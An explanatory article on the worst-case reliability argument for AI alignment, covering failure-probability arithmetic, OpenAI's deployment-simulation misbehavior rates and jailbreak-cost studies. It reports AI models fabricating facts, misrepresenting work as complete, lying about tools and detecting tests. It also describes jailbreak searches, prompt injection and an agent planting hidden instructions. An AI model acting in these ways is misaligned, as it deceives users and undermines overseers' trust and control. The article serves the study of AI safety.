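# The reliability argument for judging AI alignment by worst-case inputs

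## What the worst-case standard requires and where it came from

According to the reliability argument in AI safety, a system is safe, or aligned with what people intend it to do, only if it behaves acceptably on every input it could realistically receive, however unusual. Its supporters cite the enormous number of requests these systems handle, the people who try to break them, and the risk of irreversible harm.

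A chatbot might always give working instructions for a poison in response to one request in a million, and never do anything its developer would object to on the rest. By the standard of average behavior it is excellent, and a tester who tried a thousand ordinary requests would have about a 99.9% chance of seeing no failure. By the worst-case standard it fails completely, because anyone who sends that one request gets the instructions every time. People dispute which standard should decide whether a company may release the model, or whether anyone should call it aligned.

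### Inputs, outputs and failure probability

An input is everything a model receives before it responds: the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, any attached documents, and results from tools such as web search. Software cuts this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The model then assigns a probability to every token that could come next (*Test-Time Safety Alignment*, 2026). The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again until the response is complete.

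If the software always picks the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding, the same input gives the same output. Chatbots usually draw the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so someone who sends the same request twice may get a refusal the first time and an answer the second.

A failure is an output or action that falls below a stated standard of acceptable behavior. Each output either fails or doesn't, and p(x) is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a given input x produces a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, and define it as the probability that one output, sampled for a fixed query, shows a particular behavior. A crude way to estimate p(x) is to send x many times and count the failures. Three failures in 10,000 tries suggest a p(x) of about 0.0003.

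A single try gives little information about a probability that small. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests of the kind they had been trained to refuse. None of the requests contained a jailbreak, an input built to make a model give help that its developer meant it to refuse. With one greedy answer per request, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful help on 1.6% of them. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the best of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The exact percentages deserve some caution because an automated judge marked the answers, and with 10,000 tries per request even a tiny rate of false alarms would inflate the higher figures. Still, the results strongly suggest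 that p(x) is small but not zero for many requests.

The value of p(x) also depends on the exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. For a question about how best to spread xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated p(x) of roughly one in a million. For the most harmful paraphrase, which was worded only slightly differently, the estimate was 0.19. So the p(x) of one input can't be used as an estimate for a whole topic.

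### The two standards

The average-case standard judges a system by its failure rate over the inputs it typically receives. Write D(x) for the share of ordinary traffic that consists of input x. The quantity of interest is then the mean of p(x), weighted by how often each input comes up:

A = the sum, over all typical inputs x, of D(x) · p(x)

A system meets the standard if A stays below some chosen limit.

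The worst-case standard replaces the mean with a maximum. Write R for the set of reachable inputs, meaning those that some user, attacker or ordinary circumstance could actually put before the deployed system. Then

W = the largest p(x) among all x in R

and a system meets the standard if W stays at or below a limit ε. In the strictest version ε is zero. A model that samples from its full list of tokens gives every possible output at least some minute probability, so any version that such a model could satisfy needs an ε slightly above zero.

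As long as typical inputs are all reachable, A can never exceed W. A system that meets a limit in the worst case therefore meets the same limit on average. The converse does not hold, and the arithmetic shows how badly it fails. Since D(x) · p(x) is only one term in the sum, it cannot be larger than A, which gives

p(x) ≤ A / D(x)

Suppose A is one in a million. If an input makes up a thousandth of all traffic, p(x) can be at most one in a thousand. If it makes up a millionth of traffic or less, the bound is 1 or higher, so it doesn't constrain p(x). The poison request in the opening example is this rare.

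A second chatbot, for which p(x) is one in a million on every input, has the same A as the first. But W is 1 for the first and one in a million for the second, so if ε is one in a thousand, the first fails and the second passes. Whether one in a million is low enough depends on how many requests people send, so anyone choosing ε has to consider that number.

An average also depends on the population it is taken over. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models produce runaway, wastefully long responses. They used artificial populations of prompts built from the vocabularies of other models, and their estimates varied substantially with both the population and the model. They warn against treating the results as rates in real use. They also describe OpenAI's deployment simulation, which gets closer to real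 use by testing models on conversations that resemble those in deployment.

The worst-case standard depends on which inputs belong to R, not on the frequencies in D. A measure from Jones and colleagues falls between the two standards. Their "worst-query risk" is the largest p(x) among n queries drawn from a given population. Because the maximum is taken over a sample, it tends to rise as n grows, and it can miss a terrible input that the population very rarely yields.

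### Which inputs count, and what counts as acceptable

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 different inputs that are 100 tokens long. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but they can still belong to R because an attacker can type gibberish. An input falls outside R if nobody can deliver it, for instance because it would require an outsider to rewrite standing instructions that only the developer can change.

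Reachable inputs have to include any that could arise during deployment, even those that no tester can build on the day of release. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), Evan Hubinger repeats an example from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano about RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. Nobody knew the two primes when Hubinger wrote, so a model that misbehaved only on seeing them would pass every test anyone could construct at the time. But somebody might publish them while the model was in use.

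"Acceptable" is a much weaker requirement than "good". Hubinger takes the concept from Christiano and gives it two conditions. First, people should be content with a model that always behaves acceptably and also does well on average. Second, requiring acceptable behavior on every input should not make a hard problem much harder. Honest mistakes are therefore acceptable, as are responses that do nothing interesting. For example, a chatbot that is asked to repair a program and only apologizes politely is unhelpful, but it does not violate the worst-case standard.

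A chatbot that answered every request with the same apology would usually meet the worst-case standard perfectly, though nobody would want it. The definition intends this result, because the standard is not meant to measure usefulness. Its proponents therefore pair it with an average. They set a strict limit on unacceptable behavior across all reachable inputs and judge everything else by ordinary average performance. Requiring the best possible answer on every input would be a different standard, which no person or machine meets.

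### Where the idea came from

Computer scientists have long analyzed both the worst-case and average performance of programs, and they often consider a good average enough. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) gives the example of quicksort, a common method for sorting lists. In the worst case, its running time grows with the square of the list's length, but programmers accept that because it is usually fast.

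Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, gave the worst-case view a precise form for AI in *Learning with catastrophes*, a post dated 28 May 2016. It defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people will not tolerate it "even a single time". The post models an agent that goes through a series of episodes, each producing a transcript of what the agent observed and did, along with a reward between 0 and 1. During training, the developer can show any transcript, even an invented one, to an "oracle", such as a quality-control analyst, and ask whether it is catastrophic. After deployment there is no time to ask, and one catastrophic transcript means immediate failure.

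The oracle should mark a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible, meaning that people have a right to expect the agent to cope with them. The idea of a reachable input developed from Christiano's second condition, but it depends on whether somebody can actually deliver the input rather than on what people may fairly expect of the agent.

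Christiano then scores the agent on two numbers, the probability of a catastrophe and the total reward if none occurs. The target is to do as well as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision, which is slightly weaker than matching the best policy overall. This assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe in every environment. A commenter on the post pointed out that if the oracle looks only at outcomes, an environment could produce a disaster whatever the agent did, and then no policy would qualify. Judging the agent's action by what it could have known avoids this problem. Similarly, p(x) counts bad responses but not bad luck that follows a reasonable one.

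On 1 February 2018 Christiano argued that an average-case guarantee on the kind of data a system trained on is not sufficient, because a powerful system that fails catastrophically could quickly do irreversible damage. Developers therefore need to know that even when the system fails, on unfamiliar inputs or with small probability, it never fails too badly. Christiano distinguished "benign" failures, in which the system meets something new and performs poorly, perhaps to an attacker's advantage, from "malign" failures, in which it stays competent but works toward a goal nobody intended. Christiano thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate every benign failure in the worst case, and hoped to rule out the malign ones. Christiano expected even this to be hard, and named that difficulty among the most likely reasons why aligning AI built with existing methods might turn out to be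 impossible.

By the end of 2021, alignment researchers had made a habit of assuming the worst, and Buck Shlegeris thought they were conflating several justifications for it. His *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) distinguishes them.

- Something may be optimizing against you. If a hostile AI proposes plans and ten clever people check them for traps, the AI will probably find a trap they miss.
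- Most of the available options may simply be bad. Training might land on a misaligned model because such models are common, with nothing steering toward them. The odds then matter: if half the candidates were fine, there would be a 50% chance of a good result.
- You may want a solution that works in general. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. They know this is usually false, but a method that survives it also survives easier conditions.
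- You may want to work where effort changes the outcome most. For someone who expects things to go well, that means scenarios worse than the expected one.
- There may be a hundred separate ways to fail, each unlikely, and success may require avoiding all of them.
- People are generally too optimistic about their plans.

The reasons are worth separating because each calls for a different reply to the objection that a scenario is far-fetched. The objection has little force against the first reason, where an opponent is searching for far-fetched scenarios, but it may be decisive against the second. Shlegeris was writing about the assumptions researchers make when they choose and work on problems, which is a broader subject than a test for one model. The reliability argument draws mainly on the first reason.

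*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the nonprofit Redwood Research, recommends good average-case performance in settings where no single action is catastrophic. In settings where a single action could be catastrophic, it recommends avoiding worst-case failures.

The Alignment Research Center restated the problem in terms of probability in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a post that Mark Xu published on 13 September 2024. The post describes an imagined AI engineering assistant that reads a project description and suggests an action. A behavior is catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world, and an input is catastrophic if it would lead to such behavior. The post's central claim is that training for average performance can leave the probability of rare, very harmful events essentially uncontrolled. Searching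 for catastrophic inputs cannot rule them out either, because there are far too many inputs to search and a catastrophic one may exist even if the search finds none. The Center therefore wants to estimate how likely a catastrophic input is even when nobody can find one. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) adds that such failures can become much more common when conditions change, as with a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

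These texts disagree on how bad an event must be to count as a catastrophe. In 2016, Christiano gave the example of a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. The Alignment Research Center classes a car hitting a pedestrian as undesirable but not catastrophic, and reserves that term for events on the scale of the destruction of all life on Earth. The center also notes that blocking an AI's output could itself be catastrophic in an emergency with no safe fallback.

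### The argument in numbered form

The concern with irreversible harm goes back to Christiano's posts, and the concern with opponents appears in Shlegeris's first reason. Jones et al. and Angell et al. discuss volume of use most explicitly. The reliability argument's conclusion can serve as a rule for releasing a system ("safe") or as a verdict on the model itself ("aligned"), and someone could accept it as one but not the other.

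1. People send a widely used system so many inputs that failures will occur even if their probability on each input is very small.
2. Some people deliberately search for inputs on which the system fails, so its failure rate on typical inputs does not show how often those people will succeed.
3. Some failures do harm that nobody can undo, and a single one of them is too many.

The conclusion is that a system is safe, or aligned, only if p(x) stays below a very low limit on every reachable input, and that a low average over typical inputs is not enough.

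## How heavy use makes rare failures common

The first premise of the reliability argument says that a widely used system will fail even if it almost never fails on any single query. To check this, let N be the number of queries that people send, and suppose for now that every query has the same failure probability p. Each query adds p to the number of failures to expect, so

expected number of failures = N · p

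For the chance of at least one failure, start with the chance of none. A single query goes well with probability 1 − p. If the queries are independent, meaning that the outcome of one gives no information about the outcome of another, all N go well with probability (1 − p)^N. That leaves

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is small, (1 − p)^N is very close to e^(−Np), where e is about 2.718. Only the product Np matters, so a system with a tenth of the failure probability and ten times the traffic has about the same chance of failing at least once.

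Suppose p, the probability of failure per query, is one in a billion. After 100 million queries, the chance of at least one failure is about 10%. After a billion, when the expected number of failures is 1, it is about 63% (1 − 1/e). After ten billion, it is 99.995%. One failure per billion queries is an average, so a billion queries have a 37% chance of producing none and a 26% chance of producing two or more.

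### How many queries a large chatbot receives

In late June 2025, people on ChatGPT's consumer plans sent 2.627 billion messages a day, up from 451 million a year earlier, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). If each message had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a failure, there would be an average of 2.6 failures a day, and only about 26 days a year would have none.

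The volume is almost certainly higher now, though OpenAI's later announcements mostly count people rather than messages. Chatterji and colleagues report that in July 2025, 700 million users were sending 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. By late September 2026 ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. If the average user still sends 26 messages a week, the total is about 4.4 billion a day. This estimate is rough. Newcomers may well write less than early users did, but OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start.

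Counting messages also misses many inputs. When a model works as an agent, one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and each result is a new input on which the model might fail. But ChatGPT divides its traffic among several models and replaces them often, so no single model receives the whole daily total. A few billion queries a day is a reasonable rough value of N for the service as a whole.

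### A few inputs can carry most of the risk

In reality, the failure probability p differs from one input to the next. The expected number of failures is the sum of p(x) over all N queries people send. This equals N times the traffic-weighted average A, so the average is enough to calculate it for a given N.

The same average failure rate can describe very different systems. The two chatbots from the previous section both fail on one query in a million, so at 2.6 billion queries a day, each would fail about 2,600 times a day. In the first chatbot, all of these failures come from the same request, so a developer who finds that request can eliminate them by blocking it. The second chatbot's failures don't come from any particular request, so the developer would have to make the whole model more reliable.

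Real models seem to have a good deal of the first kind of risk. Angell and colleagues' estimates for Phi-4 imply that one person sending the most harmful paraphrase of the question about xenophobia adds as many expected failures as 190,000 people sending the original.

### Why failures come in clusters

The formula for at least one failure assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful for a chatbot. A company with a billion users runs many copies of the same model, and they all share the same flaws, whereas a thousand human clerks would make different mistakes. Users' inputs aren't independent either. A news event or a prompt that spreads on social media can give the model nearly the same input a million times in a day. Rewriting the model's standing instructions can also change p for every user at once.

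Clustering doesn't change the expected number of failures, because expectations add up whether or not the events are related, but it can greatly change how failures are spread across days. The earlier example was a system that averages 2.6 failures a day. If they are independent, about 7% of days have none, and the worst day of a typical year has eight or nine. If instead nothing goes wrong on 99 days out of 100, and on the remaining day some event triggers a shared flaw and causes 263 failures, the average is still 2.6 a day, but the worst day is about thirty times as bad. Someone who watched this system for its first month would have a 74% chance of seeing no failures.

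Uncertainty about whether a flaw exists has a similar effect. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that a model has a flaw that makes p two in a billion and that p is too small to matter. The developer's average estimate of p is one in a billion, as in the original calculation, but the chance of at least one failure in a billion queries falls from 63% to 43%, and more traffic cannot raise it much above 50%. The near-certainty in the first premise therefore depends on already being confident that the flaw exists.

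### OpenAI's deployment simulation

On 16 June 2026 OpenAI published measurements of how often its models misbehave in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the technical paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. The conversations were with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason at length before they answer.

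To forecast a model's failure rates before its release, OpenAI replays old conversations with it. Software picks user messages at random from recent traffic and cuts off each conversation after the chosen message. The unreleased model then writes the next response. A second model, GPT-5 Thinking, checks each response against written descriptions of 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the share of responses it flags for each kind is the forecast. An automated audit also looks for kinds of misbehavior not yet listed. After the release, OpenAI runs the same checks on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecasts.

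The replayed inputs resemble ordinary traffic, so the rates are much more useful for estimating Np than the results of a typical safety test. Models also have trouble distinguishing replays from real use. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with nearly all the conventional tests.

The team registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the release. It revised them on 20 April after making the simulation more realistic. By then people were already using the model, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes. The table gives Williams and colleagues' figures for flagged responses per 100,000.

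| Kind of misbehavior | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting work as complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
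| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Graphic violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Helping with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
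| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Reasoning that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast across the releases was off by a factor of 1.5. A true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be forecast as about 15 or 7. That is impressive for events this rare, but less so when compared with the simplest alternative, which is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better.

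The simulation did better where behavior changed more. It was closer than the simple guess in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For example, GPT-5.4 misstated or invented the results of its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the forecast was within 5% of the measured rate. The simulation also predicted the direction of large changes much better than OpenAI's usual hard prompts. Across three releases, it was right in 12 of 13 cases, while the hard prompts were right in seven.

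The simulation's largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do a calculation while behaving as if it had run a search. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT traffic during the period. Their audit would have caught it before release. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation forecast that the rate would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000. The measured rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

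To find the cause, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the measured rates, but this one didn't. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test setup and the real service, not from changes in what users asked. With a faithful setup, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main problem was that the software used to generate the responses differed from the live version. The team has since fixed this, which makes the error less worrying for future forecasts, but anyone who had relied on this one would have been badly wrong.

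A rate of 35.2 per 100,000 is 352,000 failures per billion messages. At that rate, a batch of 2,000 responses has about an even chance of containing at least one failure. Even the rarest behavior in the table, at 2.2 per 100,000, would occur 22,000 times per billion messages. The first premise is plainly true for failures like these, and would be true even for a chatbot with a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's traffic.

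Multiplying 352,000 by the billions of messages that ChatGPT receives each day would be a mistake, though, because the measurements cover only the Thinking models and only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. They also exclude Temporary Chats, OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex, conversations with attached files, and traffic from outside software that uses OpenAI's programming interface. Rates in the excluded traffic could be higher or lower. An automated judge also flagged the failures, so some of those counted are probably the judge's errors, and it will have missed some real failures.

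The study also provides some evidence that risk varies between inputs. OpenAI's hard prompts come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. GPT-5.4 failed on 16.9% of the hard prompts about graphic violence, about 1,200 times its rate of 13.7 failures per 100,000 ordinary responses. It failed on none of the hard prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, but still failed in that category 11.4 times per 100,000 ordinary responses. The hard set evidently contained few inputs like the ones that caused those failures. A developer may therefore know that a few inputs account for most of the risk without knowing which ones.

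The evidence on clustering is weaker. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly failure rates for the three earlier releases. The typical variation within one release was larger than the typical change from one release to the next, so a single constant p describes a deployed model poorly. Some of this variation is surely noise. The GPT-5.2 sample contained about 200,000 conversations over seven weeks, so a behavior with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear only about three times a week, and such a small count varies a lot by chance. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during these periods. Weekly averages can't show whether failures came in bursts lasting an hour or a day.

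### How much the premise proves

The formula gives 63% whether the failure is a wrong sum or working instructions for a weapon. Even a near-certain failure may do little harm, and many of the failures OpenAI measured are minor. The four most common kinds, all forms of dishonesty about facts or work, account for about 72% of the flags for GPT-5.4. They can do real damage if, for example, someone relies on a made-up fact about a medicine, but users can often notice and correct them. Asking for needless confirmation mostly wastes time. Reasoning about being tested harms nobody by itself, although it may make a safety test less trustworthy.

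Other rows in the table are much more serious. GPT-5.4 helped with violent wrongdoing at a rate equivalent to 159,000 times per billion messages, and gave unsafe help with self-harm at a rate equivalent to 37,000. Even these numbers are hard to interpret, because the category for violent wrongdoing includes any compliance with a request about violent harm or related crimes. The published rates don't separate a detailed plan for an attack from a vague answer that the person could have found in a library. Somebody also has to act on a response before it leads to harm.

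Anyone who wants to use the first premise to argue about catastrophe therefore needs the value of p for catastrophic failures specifically. It could be far lower than anything in the table. At ChatGPT's volume in June 2025, a year of traffic came to about 960 billion messages. If p for some disaster were one in a million billion, the chance of it happening at least once in that year would be only about 0.1%. To keep the chance below 1%, p would have to be no more than about one in a hundred trillion. Heavy use makes a failure common only if p is not tiny compared with 1/N, and whether that holds for catastrophic failures is an empirical question. (These figures assume ordinary traffic. Someone who deliberately searches for a failing input may succeed far more often.)

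OpenAI's simulation can't measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and a one-in-a-billion failure is 5,000 times rarer than that. OpenAI acknowledges that replaying a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million, and recommends other tests for such cases. Estimates for rarer failures have to come from those tests or from extrapolation.

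It also matters who suffers the harm. A person who sends 26 messages a week sends about 1,350 a year. If p is one in a billion, that person's chance of meeting a failure in a year is a little over one in a million, regardless of how many other people use the service. When a failure hurts only the person who sent the query, total volume adds little to what the average already shows, and the benefits of the service also grow with N. But when a failure helps a user poison someone else, the victim may never have used a chatbot, and the danger to such people grows with every query anyone sends.

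## How adversaries find the inputs that fail

An average failure rate depends on what ordinary people send, but an adversary chooses the input. An adversary is anyone who wants the system to fail, and one who knows the poison request from the opening example can send only that request, which makes the average irrelevant.

Most adversaries don't start out knowing which request will make the model fail. How dangerous they are depends on how hard that request is to find, and the simplest measure of that difficulty is what the search costs in money.

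### What a first success costs

Suppose each attempt costs c and works with probability p, independently of the others. A success then takes 1/p attempts on average, just as it takes an average of six rolls of a die to get a six. So

expected cost of the first success = c / p

If each attempt costs one cent and has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding, an attacker will spend $100 on average to succeed once. An ordinary user who sends 26 messages a week would need more than seven years to make 10,000 attempts, while a script that sends one a second would need less than three hours. About 10% of attackers would succeed for $10.50 or less, and 5% would still not have succeeded after spending $300.

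The $100 buys more if the attacker varied the input between attempts. If the attacker sent the same input 10,000 times and got one harmful response, p(x) is still one in 10,000, and another harmful response will cost another $100. If the attacker sent 10,000 different inputs and found one with a p(x) close to 1, that input will work almost every time, for anyone who has a copy. A thousand further uses would cost about $10, compared with $100,000 to get a thousand harmful responses by repetition.

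*TRACE* (2026) uses the same formula to compare defenses, dividing the average amount an attacker spends per request by the share of requests on which the attack succeeds. The more common measure is that share alone, the attack success rate. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that this rate counts an attack that works on the first query the same as one that uses up its whole budget. The paper corrects for this only mildly, since a successful attack that uses its whole budget still scores 0.8 out of 1.

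Averages can also mislead when some requests are much better protected than others. Suppose p is one in 100 for half of all harmful requests and one in a million for the rest. The first half then cost $1 each and the second half $10,000 each, although the average p, about one in 200, suggests a cost of $2. An attacker who will accept any harmful answer pays $1, but one who needs a particular answer may have to pay $10,000.

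### Blind repetition and guided search

Finding a failure by repetition takes no skill. Angell and colleagues got harmful answers just by sending plain requests many times. Deliberate attempts to break a model succeed more often than plain requests. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, the institute, a government body that tests advanced models, counted more than 62,000 harmful behaviors in 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. That is about one success in 29 attempts, so at one cent per attempt, a success would cost about 29 cents on average, though the rate varies widely between models and between attacks.

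A guided search uses the model's responses to choose the next attempt. A four-digit lock has 10,000 combinations, so someone who works through them blindly needs about 5,000 tries on average. If each wheel clicks when it reaches the right digit, 40 tries are always enough. A model's responses are a much less reliable signal than a click, but whenever they show that one attempt came closer than another, the attacker can do better than c/p.

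Some attacks succeed more often when the attacker can interact with the model more times. Cisco, which sells security products for AI, tested 15 models with single messages and with conversations in which the attacker could respond to refusals. In conversations, the success rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4, but it fell for three Amazon models. *MT-JailBench* (2026) compared attacks allowed up to 50 interactions with the same attacks limited to 10, and found that some were much less successful under the lower limit.

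*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests, using four families of automated attack. Attacks that adapted to the model's responses caused nearly all the confirmed failures (about 700 on Fable 5). These attacks were cheap to run and didn't need a human expert to steer them.

Guidance doesn't always help much, however. When *Fair ASR* (2026) gave 11 attacks the same number of queries, their ranking changed depending on what that number was, and repeated random sampling remained competitive with attacks directed by another language model. Studies that give the guided attack more queries can therefore exaggerate how much the guidance contributes.

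### Instructions planted in what an agent reads

An adversary can attack an agent without talking to it, by hiding instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent will read. Security researchers call this prompt injection. If the agent follows the hidden instructions instead of its user's, it might send private data to the attacker or delete something. The user has done nothing wrong and may never see the text that caused the failure.

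OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives scores for resistance to known attacks of this kind. When the hostile text arrived through search results or other tool calls, GPT-5.1 scored 0.423 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.910. When it arrived through connectors, which link a model to outside services, the scores were 0.649 and 1.000. These are large improvements, but if a score of 0.910 means that 9% of the attacks worked, a page carrying such an attack would still cause about 90 failures among 1,000 agents that read it.

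The attacker only has to plant the text once, and each time someone else's agent reads it is another attempt, so c can be close to zero. But the attacker usually can't see how the agents respond, which makes a guided search harder. An attacker could get around this by first practicing on a private copy of the agent.

Attackers of this kind can also be AI systems. SecurityBrief UK reported in August 2026 that one AI agent tried to plant hidden instructions for other AI systems during a test at the AI Security Institute.

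### FAR.AI's price list

In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, one reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a category. It tested Grok 4.5 from Elon Musk's AI company, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit of 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources, that can be combined in more than 100 million ways. FAR.AI ran 1,000 random combinations against each model, plus 500 that one experienced tester had put together.

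The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Each domain had 72 requests, and an attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in any one domain. To save money, the team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on 24 others, and they ran it on the full set only if it passed that round too.

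| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert attacks | Average cost per random find | Estimated cost of a first find, by domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206 (biology: over $14,200) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581 (biology: over $14,200) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
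| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The $58 and $278 are the amounts spent divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. In the simple model, these would also be the expected costs of finding the first one. Timm and colleagues' separate estimates for a first find are higher, partly because they include about 100 test requests to confirm that a method is reliable, and partly because they discount near-copies of the same idea. If the attacker skipped quick screening, the cost of a first find on Grok would rise to between $719 and $954 in the four weaker domains.

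Expertise made an even bigger difference than screening. On Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert mostly exploited the same weak points as the random search and didn't tailor the attacks to any particular model.

Neither the random search nor the expert found a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 in biology, although FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), misleadingly suggests that $58 buys an attack on Grok that works in every domain. But the counts are probably too low. The automated judge missed about 24% of the responses that human reviewers counted as successful, so some attacks that belonged above the 75% line may have been placed below it.

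### Why finding nothing proves little

Unlike the $58, the $14,200 is a statistical lower bound on the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by FAR.AI's method, if one exists. Nobody has obtained one at that price. The bound depends on how much testing FAR.AI did as well as on how strong the safeguards are. In Timm and colleagues' formula, it rises in proportion to the number of attacks tested, so ten times as many failed attacks would have produced a bound of about $142,000 for the same models.

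It is also compatible with many undiscovered jailbreaks. Let f be the fraction of possible combinations that are universal jailbreaks. The chance that 1,000 random draws all miss them is (1 − f)^1000, which is 5% when f is about 0.3%. The pool has at least 100 million combinations, so the random search can't rule out 300,000 universal jailbreaks at the usual 95% confidence level. All 500 expert attacks failed, which suggests that the real number is much lower, since expert attacks did so much better on the other two models. But an attacker needs only one universal jailbreak, and the number could still be well above zero.

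This calculation covers only the pool that FAR.AI sampled. The team deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which caused nearly all of the roughly 700 failures on Fable 5 in the June study. The two results are consistent because a method can succeed on particular requests without being universal. 0DIN, a company that pays people for finding jailbreaks, reported that 11 jailbreaks in its collection worked on Fable 5, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Anthropic suspended access before 0DIN finished testing Fable 5, so 11 is a minimum.

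### What the UK institute's experts found

Whether a search finds jailbreaks can depend heavily on who is searching, as the tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show. The AI Security Institute tested the model's safeguards in several rounds before its release on 9 July 2026. According to OpenAI, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, and didn't seem to reduce the model's skill. FAR.AI tested the released version a few days later and found nothing.

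Two differences probably explain much of this. The institute's testers could read the monitoring system's reasoning and the exact wording of its policies, and they learned immediately how it had classified each attempt. Real attackers don't have this information, so they would probably need longer. Before FAR.AI ran its test, OpenAI had also worked to block the specific jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

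OpenAI also ran automated searches for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a standard AI chip. With the safeguards running, the best jailbreak let the model solve 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark, and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. The institute's experts still found other universal jailbreaks in hours. The computing time used in an unsuccessful search is therefore a poor guide to how much effort a different searcher will need.

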